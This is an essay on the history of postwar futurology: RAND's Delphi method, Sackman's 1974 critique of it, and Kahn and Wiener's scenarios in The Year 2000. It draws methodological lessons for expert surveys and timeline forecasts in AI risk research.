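# What the rise and decline of postwar futurology teaches AI risk research

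## What postwar futurology was

Futurology was the attempt, from 1945 on, to study by some repeatable method what the world might look like in twenty or fifty years and what governments could do about it. By the late 1960s futurologists had institutes, journals, foundation grants, government clients and considerable television coverage. By the 1980s they had lost most of their scientific and political standing. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI now use similar tools, chiefly expert surveys, scenarios and computer models, and they too are studying a future that nobody has observed. Futurology is therefore a natural place to look for practices that earn lasting trust and practices that invite dismissal, as long as one also asks where the comparison fails.

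The field never settled on a name, and the choice of name often revealed something about the speaker. The historian Elke Seefried distinguishes the labels in *Shaping Tomorrow's World*. "Futures research" usually meant a scientific approach to forecasting and planning. The French *la prospective* covered forecasting but also a looser appraisal of what might come. In the United States "futurology" was largely a media word, while in West Germany *Futurologie* was associated with the political left. During the 1970s "futures studies" became the preferred term in the international networks, partly because it allowed for the knowledge of lay people.

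### From a coinage to a federation

Ossip Flechtheim, a Ukrainian-born Marxist in exile in New York, coined "futurology" in the 1940s. According to Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, he meant a more systematic kind of utopian thinking rather than a science of prediction. The early funding went to people who wanted a science of prediction. Weapons took so long to develop after the war that American planners had to guess at an enemy's capabilities decades ahead, and the US Air Force created a think tank, the RAND Corporation, partly for such work. In 1964 two RAND researchers, Theodore Gordon and the mathematician Olaf Helmer, published a long-range forecast made with the Delphi method, which questions experts in repeated rounds. Helmer hoped to handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

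The political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel started the Futuribles project in Paris in 1961. Its name combines the French words for "possible futures". The Ford Foundation funded it because it wanted a liberal alternative to the Marxist-influenced planning that was spreading in the Third World. De Jouvenel became more interested in what it means to know anything about the future. Foundation staff complained that he had strayed from the agreed subject, the prospects of democratic institutions, and Ford let the grant lapse in 1967.

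The best-known American venture was the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in 1964 with the sociologist Daniel Bell as chair. Bell convened the first meeting in October 1965, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bell, Daniel*. The members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Zbigniew Brzezinski, and Herman Kahn, RAND's theorist of nuclear war. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that three-quarters of the forty-odd contributors to the first report were natural or social scientists and that none was a politician.

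That report filled an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, titled *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Bell's opening essay is strikingly sober for something written at the height of a boom. He wrote that no reliable methods of forecasting existed, even for technology. The press had taken up the subject anyway. He cited the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had promised housewives a box-shaped robot maid, and a newspaper article about hair sprays that would attract live butterflies. Bell worried that the year 2000 was turning into a "hoola-hoop craze" and raising hopes nobody could meet. His own commission never finished its task. In an interview with Jonas Knatz, Andersson explained that the commission wanted to plan American society, but from 1967 or 1968 its members no longer shared any idea of what that society should become.

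Institutions still multiplied. The World Future Society started in Washington in 1966, and RAND scientists and Bell created the Institute for the Future as a "civilian RAND". West Germany got the Zentrum Berlin für Zukunftsforschung (Berlin Center for Futures Research) in 1968, and academies of science in the socialist states opened sections for "prognostics". The journal *Futures* first appeared in 1968 and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* a year later. *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies* (Kristóf, 2024) dates the first university course to 1966 and the first doctoral programme to 1969. Seefried cites a count of 80 to 120 books a year published on the subject around 1970 in English alone.

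The last two organisations of the boom had a global outlook. Kristóf dates the Club of Rome, an international think tank, to 1968, while Andersson says it began its work in 1969. It became famous in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, a study of whether the planet could sustain economic and population growth. The same year, futurists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met in Bucharest to create the World Futures Studies Federation, which adopted its statutes in Paris in 1973. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government sponsored the Bucharest meeting, where a party representative objected to the plural "futures" because communist doctrine allowed for only one future.

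### Three styles of thought

Seefried divides the leading figures into three styles, and the division matters because only the people in one of them promised prediction and control.

Helmer, Kahn and the West German computer scientist Karl Steinbuch represent the style she calls empirical-positivist. They thought trend data, expert judgement and computer simulation could produce forecasts good enough to plan by. Helmer accepted that many futures were possible, but he believed that analysts could estimate their probabilities and that governments could then shift those probabilities within limits.

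De Jouvenel and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker belong to the normative style. De Jouvenel argued that the future contains no facts, since reliable facts come only from the past. He called his main book *The Art of Conjecture* and avoided the word "science". On this view, the useful work was to lay out possible developments, ask which were worth wanting, and look for the present decisions that would lead to them.

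The critical-emancipatory style of Flechtheim and the journalist Robert Jungk grew out of distrust of the forecasters. Jungk went to a conference on prediction at Yale and wrote home about social engineers who were dangerously close to producing the world conflict they were predicting. He and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung complained that governments, armed forces and large corporations ordered and paid for at least four-fifths of the work. They only asserted this figure, and it is hard to know how one would count. Jungk's alternative was the "future workshop", where people who would be affected by a political decision met to imagine other outcomes.

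Talk of futurology's failure as a science is mostly about the empirical-positivists, who staked their reputation on claims that events could refute and tried hardest of the three groups to sell advice to officials. De Jouvenel's essays were not forecasts, so they could not fail as forecasts, and a workshop succeeded if its participants came away with something they could use. The groups overlapped, though. Bell wanted to set out alternatives for public choice and had little interest in prediction as such, yet Kahn served on his commission. Judging by Bell's press clippings, the wider public did not distinguish a careful list of alternatives from a prediction of robot maids.

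### Two kinds of credibility

A forecasting field has scientific credibility if specialists accept its methods, and policy credibility if officials act on its results. It can have one without the other. RAND later tested the scientific credibility of its own Delphi method by comparing it with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on human subjects.

American futurists had a fair amount of policy credibility in the 1970s. *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, describes a Futures Research Group with five analysts inside the Congressional Research Service, and an Office of Technology Assessment that advised Congress on subjects from alternative fuels to waste management. President Jimmy Carter commissioned *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, a study of population, resources and the environment to the end of the century. It came out shortly before he lost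 the 1980 election and sold 1.5 million copies, but the Reagan White House shredded it. Public fame is evidently separate from both kinds of credibility and does little for either. Congress's futures group disappeared in the early 1980s. The technology office lasted until 1995, when Congress closed it on the suspicion that its studies had a liberal bias. A field can lose policy credibility through a political complaint like this one without anyone having shown that its methods were bad.

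Historians and participants date the decline differently. Andersson puts the peak of futures research, as a concern of social scientists and planners, in the mid-1960s. Seefried dates the field's loss of scientific and public attention to the late 1970s. Rejeski and Olson place the American peak in 1980, when a World Future Society assembly set an attendance record that still stood when they wrote in 2006. The dates differ partly because Seefried's main case is West Germany. The rest of the difference comes from what each account measures, since academic interest peaked well before conference attendance did.

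The field survived, but in decline: futurists lost their claim to a science of prediction and most of their footholds in the American government, and they published considerably less. Michael Marien, who edited the field's main review of new books and articles, estimated in the mid-2000s that about half as many writings on the future were appearing as thirty years before. Kristóf gives a more positive account, in which futures studies had become a mature discipline by the 1990s, with its own theories, methods, ethics and institutions. The major citation indexes do include *Futures* and its 1969 companion, but this is mainly evidence that a community exists and reviews its own work. It doesn't show that statisticians or economists accept its methods, and Kristóf also reports growing fragmentation and a "practical breakaway from the academy" in this century.

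What broke away is mostly called "foresight", a word that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* connects especially with governments. In a foresight exercise, an organisation typically considers several futures so that it can prepare for them, without assuming that any one will happen. Rejeski and Olson list national programmes in Norway, Germany, Britain, Finland, Australia, New Zealand, Poland and Kenya, begun while formal study of the future was shrinking in the United States. Foresight kept a place in government by promising much less than Helmer had. Some foresight bodies also review past errors. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, looks for patterns in these errors, and the first it identifies is a habit of projecting present worries into the future.

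### The tools, and how to check them

In *The Future as an Object of Research* (1967), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, then a consultant to RAND, explained why forecasters relied so heavily on experts. He described three ways to predict. The first was to extrapolate past trends, but he thought this nearly useless for science and technology, where an innovation is almost by definition a break with the past. The second was to build an analytical model, as astronomers and economists do, which describes how a system works and is used to calculate a later state from the present one. Nobody had such a model of invention or of social change. The third was to consult experts, who might notice what he called a "nascent cause", a factor only beginning to take effect and not yet visible in any trend.

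This argument by elimination gives reasons to doubt trends and models, but whether experts can spot nascent causes is an empirical question. Answering it takes a long record of scored forecasts, which the field was too young to have. Rescher eventually became a critic. In *A Fallen Branch from the Tree of Knowledge* (2023), a chapter on the failure of futurology, he called the years from 1965 to 1975 a "bubble".

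Three tools recur throughout this history. Expert elicitation means collecting judgements, often dates or probabilities, from specialists by a set procedure. Helmer and Gordon, for instance, asked their panel when to expect mining on the moon. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with or without a probability. In Kahn's "Belle Epoque" scenario, written in the early 1970s, markets restore harmony to a world economy centred on the United States. A simulation model is a set of equations or rules that a computer applies step by step to calculate how a system changes over time. The model behind *The Limits to Growth* simulated population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources.

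Two standard checks on forecasts and models are calibration and hindcasting. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and success rate. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of a hundred events, about ninety of them should happen, and if only sixty do, the forecaster is overconfident. In a hindcast, a modeller runs a model over a past period and compares the result with what happened. For example, a modeller might run a population model from 1900 to 1970 and compare its output with census figures. A good fit is weaker evidence for the model if the modeller had already adjusted it to those same figures.

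Both checks require definite claims, which futurologists often did not make. The Commission on the Year 2000 offered "alternative futures" and expressly declined to prophesy, which was honest but left nothing to score. A forecast made in 1964 about the year 2000 could be checked only long after the official who paid for it had retired. Rescher identified another difficulty, which he called feedback. If a prediction of disaster leads people to prevent it, the prediction turns out false, so a useful warning can look like a bad forecast. He also cited changes in fashion, changes in what people value, and chance events such as assassinations. He thought the tools for predicting changes in values were "sadly lacking".

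AI risk research has a close counterpart to each of the three tools. In expert surveys, researchers ask AI specialists for the year by which AI will reach a stated level of ability, or for the probability that it will do so by a given year. The 1964 RAND study already included an item about computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence. AI scenarios describe, sometimes month by month, how development might go and where it could go wrong. Timeline models calculate a date or a spread of dates from assumptions about such things as computing power and the speed of research. Some are full simulations, and others are closer to trend extrapolation. Rescher's complaint about missing models applies most strongly to timeline models, because they have to represent invention itself. However, AI developers now release new systems every few months, so at least the short-range forecasts can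 be scored while the people who made them are still around.

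## The Delphi method at RAND and the attack of 1974

Rescher and Helmer had already made a case for relying on experts in their 1959 paper, *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. According to McKiernan (2007), in *Delphi technique*, they argued that expert opinion was a legitimate and even vital source of data in areas where science had not yet worked out its laws, or the conditions under which they hold.

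Calling opinion "data" treats a panel of experts as a kind of measuring instrument, with errors that a statistician could study. Helmer was still asking for a statistical model of this kind in 1964. But panels on the far future lacked the long record of scored forecasts needed to measure those errors. Analysts of reactor accidents later found a partial substitute by scoring experts on questions with known answers.

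Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) added a more practical argument. Governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, and those plans depended on guesses about the future. Since planners could not avoid guessing, they might as well collect the guesses systematically from people who knew the subject. This is hard to object to, and it gives a reason to prefer Delphi to casual guesswork, but it doesn't help a planner decide whether to believe a particular predicted date.

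The method grew out of "Project Delphi", which RAND researchers began in the early 1950s to find the most efficient and reliable way to use groups of experts. According to McKiernan, the founders disliked the allusion to the Greek oracle. They wanted to avoid the problems of committees. Gordon and Helmer quote a passage from the 1959 paper saying that when experts meet, a plausible talker wins people over, nobody wants to retract what they have said in public, and the majority pulls everyone else along. In a Delphi study, the experts therefore fill in questionnaires instead of meeting. Between rounds, the organisers send them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons.

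### The study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Slightly more than half of the respondents were affiliated with RAND, 35 as staff and seven as consultants. Engineers (20) and physical scientists (17) were the largest professional groups, compared with nine social scientists and five writers. Respondents from outside RAND included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Bertrand de Jouvenel.

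Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel answered each one. Depending on the panel, between 36 and 53 per cent of the participants answered only one questionnaire, so a panel's opinion might have shifted between rounds because people changed their minds or because different people were answering.

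The science panel's four rounds went like this:

1. The organisers asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They boiled the replies down to 49 items.
2. For each item, the respondents spread their probability over a series of periods, the last of them open-ended. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each person gave the item an even chance. They then found the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half.
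3. The organisers judged that the panel more or less agreed on ten items, announced the consensus and invited objections. From the other 39 they picked 17 that seemed worth pursuing, reworded some of them, and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
4. The panel saw the majority's date for each unresolved item, together with the minority's reasons, and gave final estimates.

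One of the 17 items concerned drugs that change personality. In the second round the median date was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2050. The organisers suspected that people were reading the question differently, so in the next round they asked about "widespread and socially widely accepted use" of non-narcotic drugs. The median dropped to 2000, with a range from 1980 to 2033. For the last round they excluded alcohol and told the panel that most respondents expected this by 2000. They also passed on the minority's view that it would take fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and public hostility would cause delays. The final median was 1983, with a range from 1980 to 2000.

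The estimate moved by 67 years, and the range shrank from 66 years to 20. The experts may not have reasoned their way to agreement, since the only argument that the organisers circulated before the last round was for a later date, and the median moved earlier. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and they were even less sure what had moved the median. The panel's membership had also changed. To separate these causes, they would have needed a comparison group that answered the reworded question without seeing the feedback.

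In four of the panels, the final range of answers to repeated questions was typically five-eighths as wide as the first, so a forty-year range would shrink to twenty-five years. Gordon and Helmer warned against making too much of this because they had dropped a number of questions on which the first answers diverged widely, and could not tell whether those answers would also have converged.

The remaining uncertainty was large. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as there were between the study and the median date. For an event with a median of 2000, it ran from roughly 1988 to 2024. Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent confident each event would have happened, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. Surveys of AI researchers ask for similar pairs of dates. The full report made clear how little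 the panels claimed to know, but its summary chapter on "the world of 1984" gave a fairly confident picture that included a permanent base on the Moon.

One panelist objected that a published forecast can change what it predicts, a difficulty Rescher later called feedback. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let f(x) be the probability that an event will happen if forecasters announce a probability of x. A forecast x is consistent if f(x) = x. If f is continuous, at least one consistent forecast must exist, because x and f(x) both stay between 0 and 1, so the graph of f has to meet the line y = x.

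For example, a war might have a 60 per cent chance if nobody announces a forecast, and each percentage point in the announced forecast might lower that chance by half a point. Announcing 40 per cent would then bring the real chance down to 40 per cent, and the forecast would be right. This refutes the charge that such a forecast is logically circular, but the practical problem remains, since nobody knows how the real chance depends on the announced one. Where an announcement makes an event more likely, as with a run on a bank, there can be several forecasts that would each prove right if announced, and no way to choose between them.

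### What the panels got right and wrong

RAND has looked back at the study with some affection. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) wrote that many of the study's predictions had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. But the panels also gave dates, so a prediction Bauman would count as a success could be a bad failure on the panel's own terms if it came true forty years late. The science panel predicted automated translators for the first half of the 1970s, and software good enough for everyday public use came decades later.

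The table gives the dates for some other items.

| Development | Median date (middle half of answers) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global communication by satellite | 1968 (1967–1970) | In operation by 1969 |
| Simple, cheap fertility control, such as a pill | 1970 (1970–1983) | On sale in the United States since 1960, and widespread by 1970 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Depends on what "reliable" means |
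| Power from controlled nuclear fusion | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station by 2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not before the 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral disease | 1994 (1983–2000) | Has not happened |

A handful of items is too few to give a success rate, but the clear hits were things that engineers or drug companies were already building or selling in 1964. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable that the space specialists expected to keep. The same panel predicted crewed flybys of Mars and Venus by 1984 and a landing on Mars by 2000. Engineers may know how long it takes to build a Moon base without having any special insight into whether a government will keep funding one.

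The population panel erred in the other direction, expecting 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, and Bauman calculates that the forecast for 2100 was off by about eighty years. The panel was right that growth would slow down, but it expected this much too soon. Compounding the growth rate of the early 1960s, about 2 per cent a year, from 1963 gives around 6.4 billion for 2000, which is closer than the panel's forecast. The panel's population curve hardly changed between the first and final rounds, although Gordon and Helmer wondered whether another round or two of argument would have made the panel less optimistic.

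The oddest item is the control of gravity. Bauman says one panelist suggested using it to lift enemy troops off the ground, but in the original, Gordon and Helmer added that idea themselves in a table of possible military uses. The science panel's median date for gravity control was before 2100, with at least a quarter of the answers at "never". Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel had not rejected it outright. A median shows where the middle of the group stands, but not whether anyone has a reason to think the event is physically possible.

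The forecasts for a machine with a high IQ are the most instructive, because the ranges from successive rounds survive. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a range of 1985 to 2025. For the final round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

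No computer could do anything like this in 2000. Language models began to score near that level around the middle of the 2020s, close to the end of the earlier, wider range of forecasts. By clarifying the question and asking it again, the organisers led the panel to agree more closely but forecast less accurately. The panel also converged partly because a much narrower question about tests had replaced a hard one about intelligence.

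### Agreement without accuracy

An expert's error is partly personal and partly shared by the whole profession, for instance because everyone has read the same optimistic papers. Rounds of feedback can shrink the personal differences, but they do not reduce the shared error unless somebody on the panel knows better and can persuade the rest. The width of the final range therefore measures how much the experts still disagree, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about how far the whole panel is from the right answer.

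In 1952 Helmer ran a Delphi at RAND on that year's presidential election. After four rounds his seven panelists converged on a victory for Adlai Stevenson, but Dwight Eisenhower won. Sackman (1974) tells the story in *Delphi Assessment*, the most thorough attack on the method, which RAND itself published. By then Delphi had spread to companies, universities and government departments in the United States, and to Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union. Sackman had examined about 150 studies and found almost no serious criticism of the technique.

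He attributed the convergence to group suggestion and illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. Sherif put people in a completely dark room with one fixed point of light. The light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who judged this illusory movement alone gave widely different figures. Once they heard each other's answers, their judgements converged on a common value within three or four sessions, about the number of rounds in a Delphi.

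Sackman also reported a 1938 study in which Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the American Communist Party's membership for the following year. The first group had no information, and half of its answers fell between 100,000 and 1,000,000. A second group saw the correct membership for recent years, about 35,000, and half of its answers fell between 33,000 and 38,000. McGregor then gave the first group figures that were five times too large, and half of its new answers fell between 160,000 and 180,000. Relative to the size of the estimates, the false figures produced at least as much agreement as the correct ones.

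Both experiments differ from a Delphi: Sherif's subjects had no knowledge to draw on, and McGregor supplied official-looking statistics where a Delphi organiser supplies the group's own opinions. They show that people will converge without any knowledge, or on false information, so convergence alone is no evidence of knowledge. In a more directly relevant study at RAND, Norman Dalkey found in 1969 that sending panelists only the medians produced as much consensus as sending the medians with reasons. If that is right, it is hard to maintain that panelists agreed because they had weighed one another's arguments.

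### Sackman's other charges

Delphi's authority came from its experts, but Sackman complained that nobody defined who counted as one. He could not find a study that listed the training and experience that qualified each panelist. Organisers tended to recruit colleagues and acquaintances, and many recruits dropped out. He cited a magazine report about a Delphi study of safe asbestos levels, done for the US government's workplace safety agency. All but one member of the study's health panel had consulted for the asbestos industry or taken its research money. The remaining member asked why anyone should guess at the biological effects when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already measured them.

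He also doubted that expertise made a difference. For several years he had asked his graduate students to put the 1964 items on automation and science in the order they expected them to happen. The correlation between a student's order and the experts' was typically about 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. Michael Bedford of Bell Canada had compared 26 experts with 25 housewives on the future of communication services in the home, and found remarkably few differences.

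This is the weakest part of the attack. Sackman's students answered about six years after the experts, in a classroom exercise for which he claimed no validity. Some of the ordering is also obvious, since simple teaching machines will presumably come before sophisticated ones. More importantly, a match between students and experts doesn't show whether either group was right. Where researchers had scored accuracy, the results slightly favoured expertise. In Robert Campbell's 1966 study of short-term economic forecasts, the more experienced groups did better in 20 comparisons and worse in 10, with two ties. Sackman took this as evidence of no difference because it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but a failure to find a clear difference in such a small study is poor evidence that none exists.

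His criticism that the questions were vague was better founded. Asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace, someone thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, someone thinking of radio the 1920s, and someone thinking of interactive services in every home the 1980s or later. Gordon and Helmer had conceded ten years earlier that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for exact dates for things that would come about gradually.

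The answers could be just as casual. Sackman timed himself as a panelist in a Bell Canada study. According to the instructions, its 207 questions should take no more than an hour. They took him 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and he told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. He compared such questions to psychologists' inkblots, in which people see what is already on their minds.

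The most important charge was that nobody had tested Delphi's results against anything outside the procedure. Supporters pointed to experiments in which Delphi groups estimated facts from an almanac, such as the population of a city. Sackman replied that success with settled facts does not carry over to complex events decades away. Joseph Martino had tried to compare old Delphi forecasts with what had happened since, but he used pooled opinion to decide what had happened, so he was checking one opinion poll against another. The second poll would have been unnecessary if the original questions had described events that anyone could look up.

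Martino also cited two panels that had forecast dates for the same 55 events. The differences between their median dates had a standard deviation of about three and a half years, which he considered highly consistent. Sackman thought this margin was far too wide for events expected within about twenty years. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the procedure was repeatable, since two panels from the same profession can easily share a mistake.

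Sackman measured Delphi against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires and found that it neglected nearly all of them. He recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had established its principles by experiment. He had not surveyed all the applications, so he called it "suggested, but not proven" that most of their results were unreliable and invalid. He showed that practitioners had no good evidence that their forecasts were right, but he did not prove the forecasts wrong. The lack of evidence was a sufficient reason for a government not to rely on them.

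RAND deserves some credit for letting the report appear. The Air Force paid for it. Sackman thanked Barry Boehm for instigating the project, and Boehm was convinced that a review by RAND was long overdue. Colleagues went over the draft in two lively "adversary" seminars. The manager who took over the project insisted on a more balanced treatment, but Sackman kept control of the conclusions.

### The defenders and the later experiments

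Sackman reported several replies from Delphi's supporters, not all of them consistent. Some said that Delphi was a tool, not a psychological test, so the psychologists' standards did not apply. Sackman answered that the standards he had used dealt with sampling, reliability and validity, which matter in any research on human subjects. Other supporters said that Delphi had proved accurate on almanac questions and short-range forecasts. If so, its accuracy could be tested, and being a tool did not exempt it from those standards.

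Others claimed that Delphi was always meant as a way to explore unfamiliar subjects and get people thinking, not as science. Sackman granted that it had some value of this kind, but he pointed out that its practitioners were publishing results in journals and corporate reports as the considered opinion of experts.

Gordon and Helmer had already given the best reply to Sackman's attack. They argued that Delphi must be judged against the available alternatives, and that vague questions, hidden bias and uneven expertise trouble ordinary committees at least as much. Sackman deliberately left out any systematic comparison with other forecasting techniques, so his report doesn't show whether an official who gave up Delphi would find a better method. He did discuss a few experiments that compared Delphi with face-to-face groups, but their results conflicted. Campbell's Delphi groups beat discussion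 groups at economic forecasting, but he had given the discussion groups no leader and a fixed timetable. In a 1970 study where groups estimated how much labour a software project would need, the face-to-face group did substantially better.

Gene Rowe and George Wright later collected experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. The most useful ones compared it with what Rowe and Wright called statistical groups, whose members answer alone and whose answers the experimenter averages. The two procedures differ mainly in the feedback, so the comparison tests whether the extra rounds improve accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and equally accurate in one.

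This is evidence against the view that feedback produces only conformity. If feedback made no difference to accuracy, a result as lopsided as 12 to two would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, assuming that the studies were independent and that researchers did not leave disappointing results unpublished. Feedback could improve accuracy if people who know little move towards the group while people who know a lot stay put, because the median would then shift towards the better informed.

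The five-to-one result is much weaker, since chance would produce one at least that good about one time in nine. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which was only modest over statistical groups. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied a review by Rowe and Wright, adds that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out the relevant conditions. Experimenters also have to know the right answer within a reasonable time. The experiments therefore favour Delphi as a way to pool judgement on questions that somebody can check, but provide little evidence about a panel's guesses about events fifty years off.

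### From scientific method to practical tool

According to the sociologist Christian Dayé, Delphi's creators first described it as a scientific method and later as a practical tool. Both ideas appear in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report. They hoped that pressing experts for their reasons might produce the nucleus of a predictive theory, and they proposed research on how to select experts, weight their answers and model their errors. They also offered the forecasts as a planning aid that might reduce the number of surprises.

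Over the following decade, the practical side prevailed. Murray Turoff introduced the "policy Delphi" in 1970 to draw out differing views on a complicated issue, so it did not need consensus. When Burt Nanus and two colleagues studied the social effects of multinational computer systems in 1973, they told readers to treat the results as something like a structured brainstorming session.

This change protected Delphi from much of Sackman's criticism, because a brainstorming session does not have to be accurate. It also meant giving up the claim that had made the method interesting to people like Helmer, that expert opinion could serve as data where theory was missing. But a policy Delphi and a forecasting Delphi both produce tables of expert opinion, and an official who receives a median date from a distinguished panel may well treat it as a forecast, whatever the organisers intended.

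Delphi has remained in use. Medical researchers use it to agree on clinical guidelines, where the aim is a recommendation that specialists will accept rather than a forecast that events could prove wrong. Social scientists use it to design projects and assess policies. It is also taught as a forecasting method. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a textbook, stresses the role of the facilitator, who has to pass on the important information because the experts never talk to each other. This gives the facilitator a lot of influence over what the panel comes to believe, as Sackman had warned.

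RAND still counts Delphi among its early contributions to long-range thinking, but the newer methods it promotes date from the 1990s and depend on computing power. In one of them, Robust Decision Making, analysts test a proposed plan against many simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails. They don't need anyone to agree on when an event will happen.

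## Herman Kahn's The Year 2000 and Shell's scenarios

Long before Robust Decision Making, RAND had another way to plan without an agreed forecast. In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked there on nuclear strategy, a subject with almost no history to extrapolate from. He wrote out imaginary crises step by step, including what started the confrontation, how each government responded, and where one of them could have backed out. An officer could compare a war plan with such a story and notice, for example, that the plan relied on a telephone line that would be gone by then. A scenario used this way only has to be plausible enough to expose a weakness in the plan, even if it is unlikely.

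In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, his own "high-class RAND", which soon had at least 80 staff. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), he began to turn from military strategy to futurology in the mid-1960s. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) listed his "scenario writing" with Delphi and computer simulation among the field's more arcane methods. In 1967 Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener compiled five years of the institute's work into *The Year 2000*, which Kahn's biographer later called "the fundamental text" of futurology.

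RAND used scenarios to test particular plans. The readers of *The Year 2000* had no plan in common, so its scenarios instead described the world for anyone curious about it, and it was natural to ask whether they would come true.

### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener explained their method in the 1967 issue of Daedalus on the year 2000. They began with thirteen long-term trends that they expected to continue, including urbanisation, rising literacy and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They then grouped the major events since 1900 into blocks of 33 years, to see what each combination of trends had produced. Finally, they extrapolated measurable quantities such as population, national output and energy.

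The result was a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. From it they derived a "standard world" and several "canonical variations". In the book, the variations fall into three groups, in which the world is more integrated, more inward-looking, or in greater disarray than the standard world.

By this definition, a surprise-free projection can be very unlikely. If a thousand different futures are possible, the least surprising one might have a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. Kahn and Wiener's own history illustrates this, since it lists the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression among the surprises of 1900 to 1933. They conceded that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of the events on their lists.

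The "standard world" in *The Year 2000* did well on things that change slowly. It projected a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000, which was only slightly too high, and its figures for China and India were close. But it also included East Germany, Czechoslovakia and a Soviet Union of 350 million people, all of which had disappeared by then.

### One hundred innovations

The easiest part of the book to check is Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred technical innovations for the last third of the century. They thought most people would welcome the first 25, while the next 25 were controversial. They included the other 50 partly to show how easily one could produce such a list. Some items were specific, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers. Others, like "new techniques in adult education", could hardly fail to come true. A few were odd, such as programmed dreams and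 artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to judge the list independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not yet": it might still happen.
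4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated were human hibernation, which appears on the list twice, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap missile defence.

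The scale is a little unfair to Kahn and Wiener because it mixes two questions, whether something happened and whether it was clever to predict it. If seven judges rated an item "okay" and the eighth chose "not yet", the average would be 2.125 and the item would fail, although seven of the eight agreed it had happened. But the result doesn't seem to depend much on this. The futurist Andy Hines, who was surprised by the low score, went through the list himself and found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close.

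Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true, the result of 45 per cent shows that they were wildly overconfident. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty, who tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim to be 90 per cent sure.

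Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood" of happening, somewhere between 65 and 90 per cent. They would still have been overconfident, but less badly. He prefers the harsher reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which it describes as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If those were the less likely items, each of the original hundred must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

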